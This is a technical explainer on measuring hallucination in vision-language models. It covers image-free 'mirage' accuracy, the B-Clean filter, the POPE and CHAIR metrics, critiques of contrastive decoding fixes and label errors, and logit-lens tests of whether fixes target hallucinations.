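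Asadi and colleagues published enough figures to correct the scores for three models on three benchmarks. The last column follows their description of the benchmarks and assumes four answer options on MMMU-Pro (university subjects) and five on MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medicine).

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Raw ratio | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
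| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
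| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Much of the accuracy remains even after the correction, which is notable for MMMU-Pro because its designers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve. But the figures don't fit one of the preprint's main claims, that every model's score without images was larger than its gain from adding them on every benchmark. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them, and on MedXpertQA-MM the gain was also larger than the score without images. The claim may rest on a different set of runs.

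The correction removes only the effect of blind guessing. A model that uses the text to rule out two implausible options and guesses between the other two will get 50% right, and its corrected score will still be above zero, as it should be. As with text and speech, the totals also don't show how many individual outcomes changed. In the example with 80% and 60%, the image might have changed the outcome on as few as 20% of questions or as many as 60%.

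### The chest X-ray result

The preprint's best-known result is on ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions and answers with the images removed. On the private test questions, the model beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

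The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, took this result as a sign that something is "deeply wrong". The result is a serious problem for the benchmark, since a model can get the top score without seeing the X-rays. It is much weaker evidence about the leading models, because the top-scoring model was not one of them and cannot take images. That model was also trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, where it could learn which answers tend to go with which wording.

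### Guessing and assuming

To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving out the image and saying nothing. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks they tested when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without that instruction in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

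Telling a model to guess therefore seems to underestimate how many questions it can answer from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works differently when it assumes an image is there, drawing on patterns it doesn't use when guessing. That is possible, but the instruction to guess also asked the model to write out its reason, and they tested only GPT-5.1. The drop in accuracy can't show what changed inside the model.

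### Filtering the questions with B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter, B-Clean, for comparing models on questions that need the image:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images, and don't mention that they are missing.
2. Remove every question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the removed questions, then remove whatever else it answers correctly.
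4. Run all the models with images on the questions that remain.

Without the optional step, the filter removed 74–77% of the questions in each of the three benchmarks. It left 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA.

Many of these removals may be due to luck, because one correct guess by any model is enough to discard a question. Three models choosing at random among four options would remove 58% of the questions, and ten models would remove 94%. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to five models and a mixed set of benchmarks. It flagged 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 69.9% expected from independent random guessing. Lucky guesses are much less likely on open-ended questions other than yes/no ones, and the rule flagged 17.5% of those. It would be better to test the model on each question several times, with the options in a different order, and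 remove the question only if the model was right more often than chance.

The filter also discards questions on which the image helped. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 717 MicroVQA questions correctly with images, but the filter kept only about 56 of them. The model had answered 335 correctly without images, so it got at least 326 of the removed questions right only with the image. The filter removed these because another model had answered them without it.

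Asadi and colleagues point out that the models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. In both cases GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place, and the gap between them after the swap was about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM. These gaps are too small to tell which model is better at using images.

### Is the fault in the questions or the model?

One objection is that the benchmark results expose badly designed questions, and that a model that can answer without an image may still use one when it has it. Asadi and colleagues partly agree. They write that they don't claim models never use images, and Mohammad Asadi, the first author, told Live Science that models are "very good at interpreting images" (*AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*).

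On MMMU-Pro, their own filtered results support the reply. With images, the three models correctly answered 67–73% of the remaining questions, every one of which all three had failed without images. A model that guessed again would get about 25%, or 33% if it avoided its previous wrong answer. On MicroVQA, the same models scored only 15–23%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The filter may have left questions that are too hard for them even with the image.

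Results on newer models also show that dependence on the image varies greatly with the material. Ahmed and colleagues gave 4,751 questions to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without images. On DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, average accuracy rose from 12% without images to 89% with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, the images added only 1.2 points. The three models in the table above gained 17–40 points on that benchmark, but they could reason at length, whereas Ahmed and colleagues cut off most replies at 128 tokens. GPT-5.5 also returned nothing for 79% of the questions when it had no image, so its results cover a small, unrepresentative set of questions.

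The reply doesn't justify the answers to Phantom-0. Nobody can read a number plate from the wording of a question, so the only good answer is that there's no image.

### Showing the wrong image

Swapping the image tests a model while still giving it an image. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models questions with the right image, a wrong image from the same field, a wrong image from another field, or a black image. They report mirages as a share of all inputs, but a quarter of the inputs had the right image, so the highest possible rate was 75%. As a share of only the inputs with wrong or black images, the rates were 76% for Claude Opus 4.8, 92% for Kimi K3 and 97% for GPT-5.4.

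These rates probably overstate how often models invent content. The judge received only the text of the reply and checked it for expressions of doubt, so a model that accurately described the wrong image could still count as producing a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues compared a text-only judge with one that also received a caption of the image shown. Across ten unmodified open models, mirage rates were 70–98% with the text-only judge and 45–88% with the judge that had the caption.

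The models did much better when Miah and colleagues asked them to first classify the image as related, unrelated or blank. The rate fell to 15% for Claude Opus 4.8, 16% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GPT-5.4. These models can evidently detect most unsuitable images but often don't mention the problem unless asked. The classification step didn't help every model. Phi-3.5-Vision also had a low rate, but it got there by calling nearly every image unrelated.

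Replacing an image with an unrelated one can show that the image influenced the answer, even when the model doesn't flag the mismatch. Miah and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about an area near the abdominal wall in a CT scan. It described free air in the abdomen when given the right scan, but answered "the liver" when given an unrelated image. The second answer has no support, but the change suggests that the model wasn't relying only on the wording of the question. A single changed answer could also be random variation.

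Replacing only the relevant part of an image tests whether the model used that part. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) replaces an object with a different one and asks whether the original is there. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, still said yes 63% of the time, and Qwen3-VL-32B did so 35% of the time. A swap can make a model much less confident in its answer without changing that answer, so the model's probabilities, where available, are more informative than the answer alone.

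*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) describes an image-swap test for models that write that they are rechecking an image. After the model reasons about one image, the researchers add a line such as "Wait, let me check the image again" and replace the image before the model continues. A model that rechecks the image should detect that its earlier reasoning no longer fits. If it doesn't detect this, it may not have rechecked the image, or it may have done so but relied on its earlier text.

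Telling whether a model ignored the image on a particular question is harder. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, label a reply as mirage-like if the model gives the same answer in similar words without the image. But a model that answers "yellow" by default when asked a banana's color will give the same answer even when it uses a photo of a yellow banana. Ben-Levi and colleagues trained linear probes on hidden states recorded with the image present, using pairs of near-identical questions with different labels. The probes predicted the label correctly 57–81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers suggest that some mirages come from the wording alone and others from a false image represented inside the model, but they call their evidence correlational and leave interventions to test this to future work.

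## Judging a hallucination fix by its benchmark score

A fix for hallucination can raise a model's benchmark score while making the model hallucinate more. One example is contrastive decoding, a family of fixes that change how a model picks its next word without retraining it. On one widely used set of questions, the best-known version raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, from 87.1% to 88.6%, but the model also reported absent objects as present almost four times as often.

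### The two standard tests

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, introduced POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions name an object that is in the image and half name one that isn't. The most common version takes 500 photographs from COCO, a dataset in which people have labelled 80 kinds of object, and asks six questions about each. It has three splits, which share the questions about present objects and differ in how they choose the absent ones:

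- The random split picks absent objects at random.
- The popular split picks absent objects that are common in the dataset as a whole.
- The adversarial split picks absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the photograph, such as a knife where there is a fork.

With two further image datasets, A-OKVQA and GQA, the benchmark comes to 27,000 questions, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025).

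Let $t$ be the share of present objects to which the model answers "Yes", and $f$ the share of absent objects to which it does. Object hallucination on this test is $f$. Because the two groups are equally large, accuracy $A$, the overall share of "Yes" answers $Y$, and F1, which is POPE's main score, are

$$A = \frac{t + (1 - f)}{2} \qquad Y = \frac{t + f}{2} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2t}{1 + t + f}$$

A model that always answers "Yes" gets 50% accuracy and an F1 of 66.7%, while one that always answers "No" gets the same accuracy but an F1 of zero. MultiModal-GPT, one of the models Li and colleagues tested, had an accuracy of 50.03% and an F1 of 66.68% on the random split, so it was answering "Yes" to nearly every question.

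CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) dates from 2018 and tests free descriptions. Software picks out the objects that each caption mentions and compares them with the image's labels. It gives two scores:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

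If ten captions mention 40 objects, and three of those are absent and fall in two captions, $\mathrm{CHAIR}_I$ is 7.5% and $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ is 20%.

CHAIR is sensitive to how much a model writes. When Li and colleagues asked an early LLaVA model for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", its captions grew by about 40% and its $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the style of the preceding text also matters. LLaVA-1.5-7B continued 120 captions after either a neutral passage or one full of colours and adjectives, neither of which mentioned any new objects. $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ was 20.0% after the neutral passage and 31.7% after the descriptive one. $\mathrm{CHAIR}_I$, the share of named objects that were hallucinated, hardly moved (23.7% and 24.1%), but the model named 195 objects after the descriptive passage and 135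 after the neutral one, so more captions contained a mistake. A fix that makes captions plainer or shorter can therefore improve $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ without improving the model's visual perception.

### How contrastive decoding works

Contrastive decoding runs the model twice for each new token, once normally and once with a deliberately degraded input. It then subtracts the second set of logits from the first:

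$$\ell_{\mathrm{CD}}(w) = (1 + \alpha)\,\ell_{o}(w) - \alpha\,\ell_{d}(w)$$

Here $\ell_o(w)$ is the logit of token $w$ in the original run, $\ell_d(w)$ is its logit in the degraded run, and $\alpha$, often 1, sets the strength of the correction.

The idea is that degrading the image should lower the model's score for an object it correctly sees, but not for one it guesses from the language prior. Suppose a photograph of a kitchen shows a kettle but no fridge. The model gives "fridge" a logit of 3 whether the image is clear or noisy. It gives "kettle" 2.8 from the clear image and 1 from the noisy one. Without a correction, the model names the fridge. With $\alpha = 1$, the logit for "fridge" is still 3, but the logit for "kettle" rises to 2 × 2.8 − 1 = 4.6, so the model names the kettle.

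The main versions degrade the input in different ways:

- Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds random noise to the image.
- Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image and puts a disruptive role in front of the instruction, such as telling the model that it is a confused object detector.
- Self-introspective decoding (SID) discards most of the visual tokens after the first few layers and keeps those that received the least attention.

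Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed ICD in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* after finding that such prefixes made a model hallucinate more, especially about objects that often occur together. They reasoned that if a prefix brings out the hallucinations, subtracting its effect should remove them.

The subtraction has an awkward side effect. A nonsensical token with a low logit in the original run can rise to the top if its logit in the degraded run is far lower still. All three versions therefore include a plausibility constraint, which discards any token whose original probability is too far below that of the favourite. A token $w$ stays in the running only if

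$$p_o(w) \geq \beta \max_{v} p_o(v)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, a token must be at least a tenth as probable as the most probable token to remain a candidate. This cutoff was intended as a safeguard, and it uses only the original run, not the contrast.

### More "Yes" answers

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that the improvements on POPE come from two side effects unrelated to hallucination. One is a general shift towards answering "Yes". The other is that the plausibility constraint removes much of the randomness from sampling.

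They isolated the shift by using greedy decoding throughout. The table gives their accuracy and "Yes" shares for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The rates in the last two columns are calculated from those published figures, assuming POPE's half-and-half balance: $t = Y + A - \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $f = Y - A + \tfrac{1}{2}$.

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | "Yes" when present (calculated) | "Yes" when absent (calculated) |
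|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| COCO random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| COCO random | SID | 87.9% | 42.3% | 80.2% | 4.4% |
| GQA adversarial | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
| GQA adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% |
| GQA adversarial | SID | 79.9% | 57.8% | 87.7% | 27.9% |

On COCO random, VCD raised the rate of false "Yes" answers from about 2.1% to 7.8%. The split has 1,500 questions about present objects and 1,500 about absent ones. Without VCD, most of the model's errors were missed objects. With it, the model confirmed about 130 more present objects but also claimed about 85 more absent ones. Accuracy went up because it counts both kinds of answer equally and the new correct answers outnumbered the new errors. But if hallucination means claiming that an absent object is there, VCD made it worse.

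The same trade-off lowered accuracy on GQA adversarial, where VCD raised correct "Yes" answers by about 6 points and false ones by about 12. The calculated rates also give the F1 of 80.6% that Yin and colleagues report for VCD on this set, which supports the assumption of balance.

A quick way to spot this pattern is to subtract the change in accuracy from the change in the overall "Yes" share, which gives the change in the rate of false "Yes" answers. Yin and colleagues tested three models on the three COCO splits, and by this calculation both VCD and SID raised that rate in all nine cases.

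The shift happens because the degraded run leans towards "No". With a noisy image, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes" to only 28.2% of the COCO random questions. Suppose an object is absent, and "Yes" scores 0.5 below "No" in the original run and 2 below it in the noisy one. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected difference is 2 × (−0.5) − (−2) = 1 in favour of "Yes", so the correct "No" becomes a wrong "Yes". Yin and colleagues think the noise simply hides things. When they asked how many uncut fruits were in a picture, the model's count fell from four to three, two and zero as they added noise. Contrastive decoding depends on the degraded run hallucinating, but on POPE that run mostly fails to detect the object.

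One of their figures for the degraded runs must be wrong. They report that SID's degraded run had an accuracy of 79.0% on COCO random and answered "Yes" 23.6% of the time. The correct answer is "Yes" for half the questions, so a model that says "Yes" 23.6% of the time can be right on at most 73.6% of them. Their other figures for these runs are possible and show the same lean towards "No".

Yin and colleagues attribute the gains to balance, because answers on COCO lean towards "No" and more "Yes" answers bring the split closer to even. In their own results, a more even split didn't always raise accuracy. On the random split of A-OKVQA, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's share of "Yes" answers from 44.1% to 47.8%, but accuracy fell from 88.8% to 87.7%. Extra "Yes" answers help only if more of them concern present objects than absent ones. With greedy decoding, VCD's gains on COCO didn't extend to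 the photographs in A-OKVQA and GQA, where it lowered accuracy in all twelve comparisons.

### Sham methods

Yin and colleagues then built two methods that only make a model more likely to answer "Yes", without giving it any more information about the image. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close.

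The second sham method beat VCD in all nine COCO comparisons. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on the random split, it scored 89.6%, one point above VCD, and by the same arithmetic it had fewer false "Yes" answers (4.6%). The prompt alone scored 87.6%. On the GQA adversarial split, the second sham scored 76.4%, below VCD's 78.0%, because the model was already answering "Yes" too often.

When a sham scores as well as a fix, the score can't be used to distinguish them, but the fix may still have a useful effect. Yin and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the gains "entirely unrelated" to hallucination. The rise in false "Yes" answers is more direct evidence, but it comes from older models and one kind of question.

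Results on other benchmarks with greedy decoding support the same conclusion. VCD raised $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ from 21.6% to 25.4%, and SID raised it to 24.9%. Both also lowered scores on MME, a general test that includes many yes/no questions. If either method had made the model rely more on the image, its captions should have improved.

### Comparing with the wrong baseline

Many papers on contrastive decoding compare it with ordinary sampling, which is a poor way to answer a yes/no question. When asked whether an image contained a cell phone, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding always gives the correct answer, "No", while sampling answers "Yes" about one time in eleven. The plausibility constraint fixes this without any contrast. With $\beta = 0.1$, "Yes" needs at least a tenth of the probability of "No", or 9.12%, so the constraint removes it and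 leaves only "No".

Yin and colleagues tested the constraint alone. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on COCO.

| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.6% | 82.4% | 80.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 85.4% | 84.1% | 81.8% |
| Sampling with VCD, including the constraint | 87.8% | 85.8% | 81.1% |
| Greedy | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |

On the random split, VCD scores 4.2 points higher than sampling and 0.7 points higher than greedy decoding (temperature 0). On the adversarial split, it scores 2.5 points lower than greedy decoding. In practice, greedy decoding could provide most of the benefit without extra computation, whereas VCD roughly doubles the computation.

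With the constraint, sampling can still pick a less likely answer. The model would sometimes answer "Yes" if that had a probability of 20%, for example, which explains why the constraint alone scores lower than greedy decoding. On the random split, the constraint accounts for 1.8 points of VCD's 4.2-point gain, although Yin and colleagues claim it accounts for "nearly all" of the gain. Much of the rest probably comes from the model answering "Yes" more often, 46.4% of the time with VCD and 39.8% with sampling. On the adversarial split, the constraint scores higher without VCD than with it.

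The results in Wang and colleagues' paper on ICD can't separate the effect of the contrast from that of the constraint. On COCO random, ICD raised InstructBLIP's accuracy from 80.7% to 86.4%. The share of present objects the model confirmed rose by only 1.5 points, while false "Yes" answers fell from about 18% to 7 or 8% (calculated from the published scores), which is a shift away from "Yes". But the paper describes the default answers as sampled, and the constraint removes many of the errors that sampling introduces.

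### The case for contrastive decoding

Chen and colleagues accept much of this criticism of POPE scores but argue that some versions of contrastive decoding carry a useful signal. They tested four versions on all three COCO splits together. VCD and SID raised both correct and false "Yes" answers, as before, and ICD lowered both. Only AvisC improved both, raising correct "Yes" answers from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowering false ones from 8.1% to 7.0%. It builds its degraded run by keeping the visual tokens with unusually high attention and setting the rest to zero.

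Less randomness can produce that result, though a shift towards "Yes" can't. Chen and colleagues' baseline used sampling. Yin and colleagues' greedy results for the same model average about 76.2% correct and 5.2% false "Yes" answers over the same three splits, slightly better than AvisC on both. The two studies may have used different prompts, so these small differences mean little. Still, AvisC's improvement seems no larger than that from greedy decoding alone.

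Chen and colleagues' main evidence comes from a new benchmark that avoids yes/no answers. It has 2,000 photographs, each with one object that is present and four that are absent, and the model picks a letter. They measure how far the subtraction favours the right option $g$ over a wrong one $h$, before the constraint applies:

$$\mathrm{CGM}(g,h) = [\ell_o(g) - \ell_d(g)] - [\ell_o(h) - \ell_d(h)]$$

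A positive value means the correction helps the right option. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the value averaged over the wrong options was positive on 98.3% of questions with AvisC, 93.6% with ICD, 74.7% with SID and 41.6% with VCD. Accuracy rose from 71.1% to 83.1% with AvisC and 81.5% with SID, but fell to 69.2% with VCD. SID corrected 288 answers and made 81 right answers wrong, while AvisC corrected 255 and made 15 wrong. Tripling the strength of the correction raised AvisC's accuracy to 87.2% and lowered VCD's to 63.3%.

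This is good evidence that the versions differ and that results for VCD shouldn't be generalised to all of them. It is weaker evidence that AvisC corrects hallucinations. If a degraded run carried no information and gave every option the same logit, subtracting it would never change which option ranks first, yet the measure would be positive whenever the model already favoured the right answer. Accuracy under sampling would also rise, because with $\alpha = 1$ the subtraction doubles every difference between logits, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. Tripling the strength would sharpen the choice further and raise accuracy again. A good deal of AvisC's improvement could come from this sharpening. Chen and colleagues sampled all their answers, and a greedy baseline would show how much of it does.

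On captions, the evidence is strongest for SID. In Chen and colleagues' test on AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, SID cut the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 46.4% to 39.0%. It also covered slightly more of the objects that were there, so the improvement didn't come just from saying less. AvisC, the best performer on the five-option questions, did slightly worse than the baseline. But on CHAIR, Yin and colleagues found that SID raised the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 23.2% to 25.2% under sampling. The two tests used different images and sampling settings, and neither study explains the conflict.

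### Errors in POPE's own labels

POPE treats COCO's labels as the truth, but many are wrong. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-label all 500 photographs. Of the official "Yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, for example because it was unclear whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Of the official "No" answers, only 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous.

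Because the errors are so lopsided, the original labels reward a model for saying "Yes". If COCO's labels list a motorcycle where there is only a scooter, a model that claims a motorcycle gets a point for hallucinating. Of the 1,500 questions labeled "Yes", about 140 have a wrong label and about 207 are ambiguous. VCD's gain on the random split came from roughly 130 additional "Yes" answers to these questions. The published totals don't show how many of those answers were to questions with bad labels, but it could be a large share.

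The label errors also cast doubt on the supposed lean towards "No". By the corrected labels, someone who saw every photograph perfectly would answer "Yes" to between 38.6% and 46.2% of the random-split questions, depending on how they treated the ambiguous ones, so 50% is the wrong target. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes" to 39.2%, which is within that range. The model may still be missing many objects, but its "Yes" share alone doesn't show that.

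Correcting POPE's labels changes which models score best. InternVL2.5-26B ranked first of 17 models on average F1 with the original labels and tenth with the corrected ones, while InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. On the random split, the corrections nearly doubled the number of false "Yes" answers for most models, from 60 to 111 for InternVL2.5-26B. Small differences between strong models are especially unreliable. *SpecLook* (2026) speeds up models that inspect images in several steps by answering after a single look when the system judges it safe. The original labels counted 234 of these early answers as wrong. With the corrected labels, 137 of them were right and 41 were dropped as ambiguous. The proportion of apparent errors that come from bad labels will be lower in general, because these were answers the system had judged safe.

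Even with corrected labels, the test is still easy for many models. Neuhaus and Hein note that many get over 90% of both kinds of question right, and they recommend using harder benchmarks alongside the test.

### Fixes that fail on verbs

A method that really makes a model rely more on the image should also help with things other than objects. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested this with actions in *Verb Mirage* (2026). They used photographs of people with labelled actions and changed only the verb in the question. If someone is holding a cup, the model might be asked whether anyone is washing a cup. The cup is present either way, so recognising it isn't enough to answer correctly.

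The models compared had F1 scores of 82–88% on POPE and 61–74% on verbs. LLaVA-1.5 said "Yes" to 97% of the actions that were taking place and to about 71% of those that weren't (the second figure is calculated from its published scores). Its errors on verbs are mostly false "Yes" answers, whereas its errors on COCO's objects are mostly "No" answers about objects that are present. A fix that works by adding "Yes" answers therefore wouldn't help on verbs.

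Wang and colleagues applied several existing fixes to LLaVA-1.5. OPERA and Nullu, like VCD, need no training. OPERA discourages the model from relying too heavily on a few summary tokens, and Nullu edits the model's weights to remove a direction associated with hallucination. Octopus trains the model to choose between versions of contrastive decoding, and HaloQuest is a training set designed to reduce hallucination. The table shows accuracy on questions that name the object.

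| Method | Yes/no questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| No fix | 52.2% | 57.4% |
| VCD | 52.4% | 54.3% |
| OPERA | 42.5% | 57.3% |
| Nullu | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| Octopus | 52.1% | 46.6% |
| HaloQuest | 70.6% | 55.2% |
| Training on action data | 78.5% | 61.7% |

Unlike POPE, this test doesn't have equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers. Judging from the scores, "Yes" is the right answer to only about a third of the yes/no questions, so a model that always said "No" would get about 66.5%. HaloQuest's apparent success is therefore small, and its multiple-choice score went down.

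Wang and colleagues' own remedy, training on action data, needs the same scrutiny. It cut false "Yes" answers from about 71% to 17%, but correct "Yes" answers also fell, from 97% to about 69%. Much of the gain could come from a greater tendency to answer "No". The multiple-choice results are better evidence because "No" isn't an option. Those scores rose by 4.4 points when the question named the object and by 9.8 points when it didn't.

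Wang and colleagues also used LLaVA-1.5's probability of "Yes" to rank images by how likely they were to contain an action. This ranking was better than that of a version of the image-recognition model CLIP trained on the same kind of data. The result suggests that LLaVA-1.5 can tell likely actions from unlikely ones better than its answers show, because its threshold for answering "Yes" is far too low.

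### Checks for a claimed gain

Contrastive methods are still appearing with POPE gains as evidence, and the same checks work for other kinds of fix:

- **Compare the fix with greedy decoding.** This matters most when the method has a plausibility constraint or multiplies the logits. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026), which also looked for the effect inside the model, asks for this baseline too.
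- **Look at the share of "Yes" answers before and after.** *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) reports gains over both regular decoding and VCD, and notes that all the models confirmed too few of the present objects. Extra "Yes" answers are most likely to pay off in that situation. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) is more informative, because it reports "Yes" shares beside accuracy and compares them with greedy decoding. A share closer to half still isn't proof of fewer hallucinations.
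- **Work out the false "Yes" answers, ideally with RePOPE's labels.** The formula above works only for balanced questions, and the corrected set isn't balanced, so there the false answers have to come from a direct count. For captions, the equivalent is to check how many objects the model mentions and how many of the real ones it covers.
- **Try a sham that can't improve the model's vision.** For yes/no questions, this can be a prompt that favours "Yes", adjusted until it gives the same "Yes" share as the fix. For contrastive decoding, it can be a degraded run with the same logit for every token. The fix has to beat the sham by more than the scores vary between runs.
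- **Test a second kind of hallucination in a different format.** *H-POPE* (2024) extends POPE to attributes and includes questions that give one object a property belonging to another in the same image. Multiple-choice questions about verbs are another option, and they remove the advantage of favouring "Yes" or "No".

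## Testing inside the model whether a fix targets hallucinations

A fix that suppresses hallucinations has to act differently when the model is hallucinating and when it isn't. If a photograph of a kitchen shows a kettle but no fridge, the fix should make "Yes" less likely when the question is about the fridge but not when it is about the kettle. If it moves both answers by the same amount, it has only changed how readily the model says "Yes".

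Contrastive decoding suits this test because its developers claim that it selectively targets hallucinations. *YARD* (2026), a recent version, makes this claim. Anyone with access to a model's weights can check it by measuring how the subtraction affects each answer.

### Two ways to read a hidden state

The first tool is the linear probe, which tests whether a model's hidden states encode whether an object is in the image. Researchers run the model on many questions, save the hidden state at one layer for each, and fit a weighted sum of its numbers that separates "present" from "absent". They then score the probe on questions not used in the fitting. Repeating this at every layer shows how early the information becomes readable.

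The probe is deliberately simple. *Grounding Probes* (2026) explains that a linear probe recovers only what the hidden states already encode linearly, while a probe with several layers can compute the answer itself. Even a linear probe finds only what the researcher chose to look for. According to course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability group, the result may not reflect how the model does its own task. For example, a probe could detect "no fridge" in a hidden state that later layers never use for that task.

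The logit lens needs no training. It gets a provisional answer by passing an intermediate hidden state through the model's own output layer. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, after finding that GPT-2's provisional guesses tended to go from nonsense to plausible words and then to the final prediction. The lens works because layers add to the hidden state, so a direction tends to keep its meaning from one layer to the next. But a model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, and the lens would then return gibberish.

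The lens can also miss information that is there. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in a passage. The word appeared in the lens only at the last few layers, although the model must have kept some record of it until then.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails on some language models, including BLOOM and GPT Neo, and proposes a version with a small trained correction for each layer. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), lens readings differed between correct and hallucinated answers in four of five multimodal models, but not in Llama-3.2-Vision, whose separate cross-attention layers leave no single layer-by-layer path for the lens to follow.

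### What the subtraction adds to an answer

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking CD*, used both instruments on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They ran the model on the 9,000 POPE questions based on COCO, once with the clean image and once with the noisy image that VCD uses. They took lens readings at the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, both at the input and after each of the 32 layers. They calculated a margin from each reading by subtracting the highest logit for any form of "No" from the highest for any form of "Yes". A positive margin means the provisional answer is "Yes".

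If $m^E_\ell$ is the margin at layer $\ell$ with the clean image and $m^A_\ell$ is the margin with the noisy one, the margin after contrastive decoding is

$$m^{\mathrm{CD}}_\ell = m^E_\ell + \alpha\,\Delta_\ell \qquad \Delta_\ell = m^E_\ell - m^A_\ell$$

At the usual strength, $\alpha = 1$, VCD adds the shift $\Delta_\ell$ to the answer. To correct a hallucinated "Yes", the shift has to be negative and larger in size than the original margin.

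Bendre and colleagues restricted the test to the 3,710 questions that the model answered "Yes", because only that answer can claim that an absent object is present. By COCO's labels, 257 of these answers were hallucinations and 3,453 were correct.

On the hallucinated answers, the shift averaged +1.61. Margins are in log-odds, so this multiplies the odds of "Yes" by $e^{1.61}$, or about five. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a margin of 0.5, or a probability of 62%, when asked about the missing fridge. A shift of +1.61 raises the margin to 2.11 and the probability to 89%, so VCD has made the model more certain that the fridge is there. Bendre and colleagues report that the vast majority of hallucinations shifted in this direction.

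The plausibility constraint prevents this form of contrastive decoding from correcting the most confident hallucinations, even with a perfect shift. With $\beta = 0.1$, the constraint discards "No" once the margin exceeds 2.3. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 95%, the answer stays "Yes" whatever the degraded run contains.

### Does the shift distinguish hallucinations?

A positive average shift doesn't show that a fix targets hallucinations, because the shift might still be smaller on hallucinations than on correct answers. Bendre and colleagues therefore also calculated a selectivity score (an AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a lower shift than a randomly chosen correct answer. A fully selective fix scores 1, and a fix whose shift is unrelated to whether an answer is a hallucination scores 0.5.

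VCD scored 0.523, which is indistinguishable from random guessing because chance alone can move the score by about 0.04 in either direction with groups of this size. ICD and SID both did better, scoring between 0.639 and 0.691.

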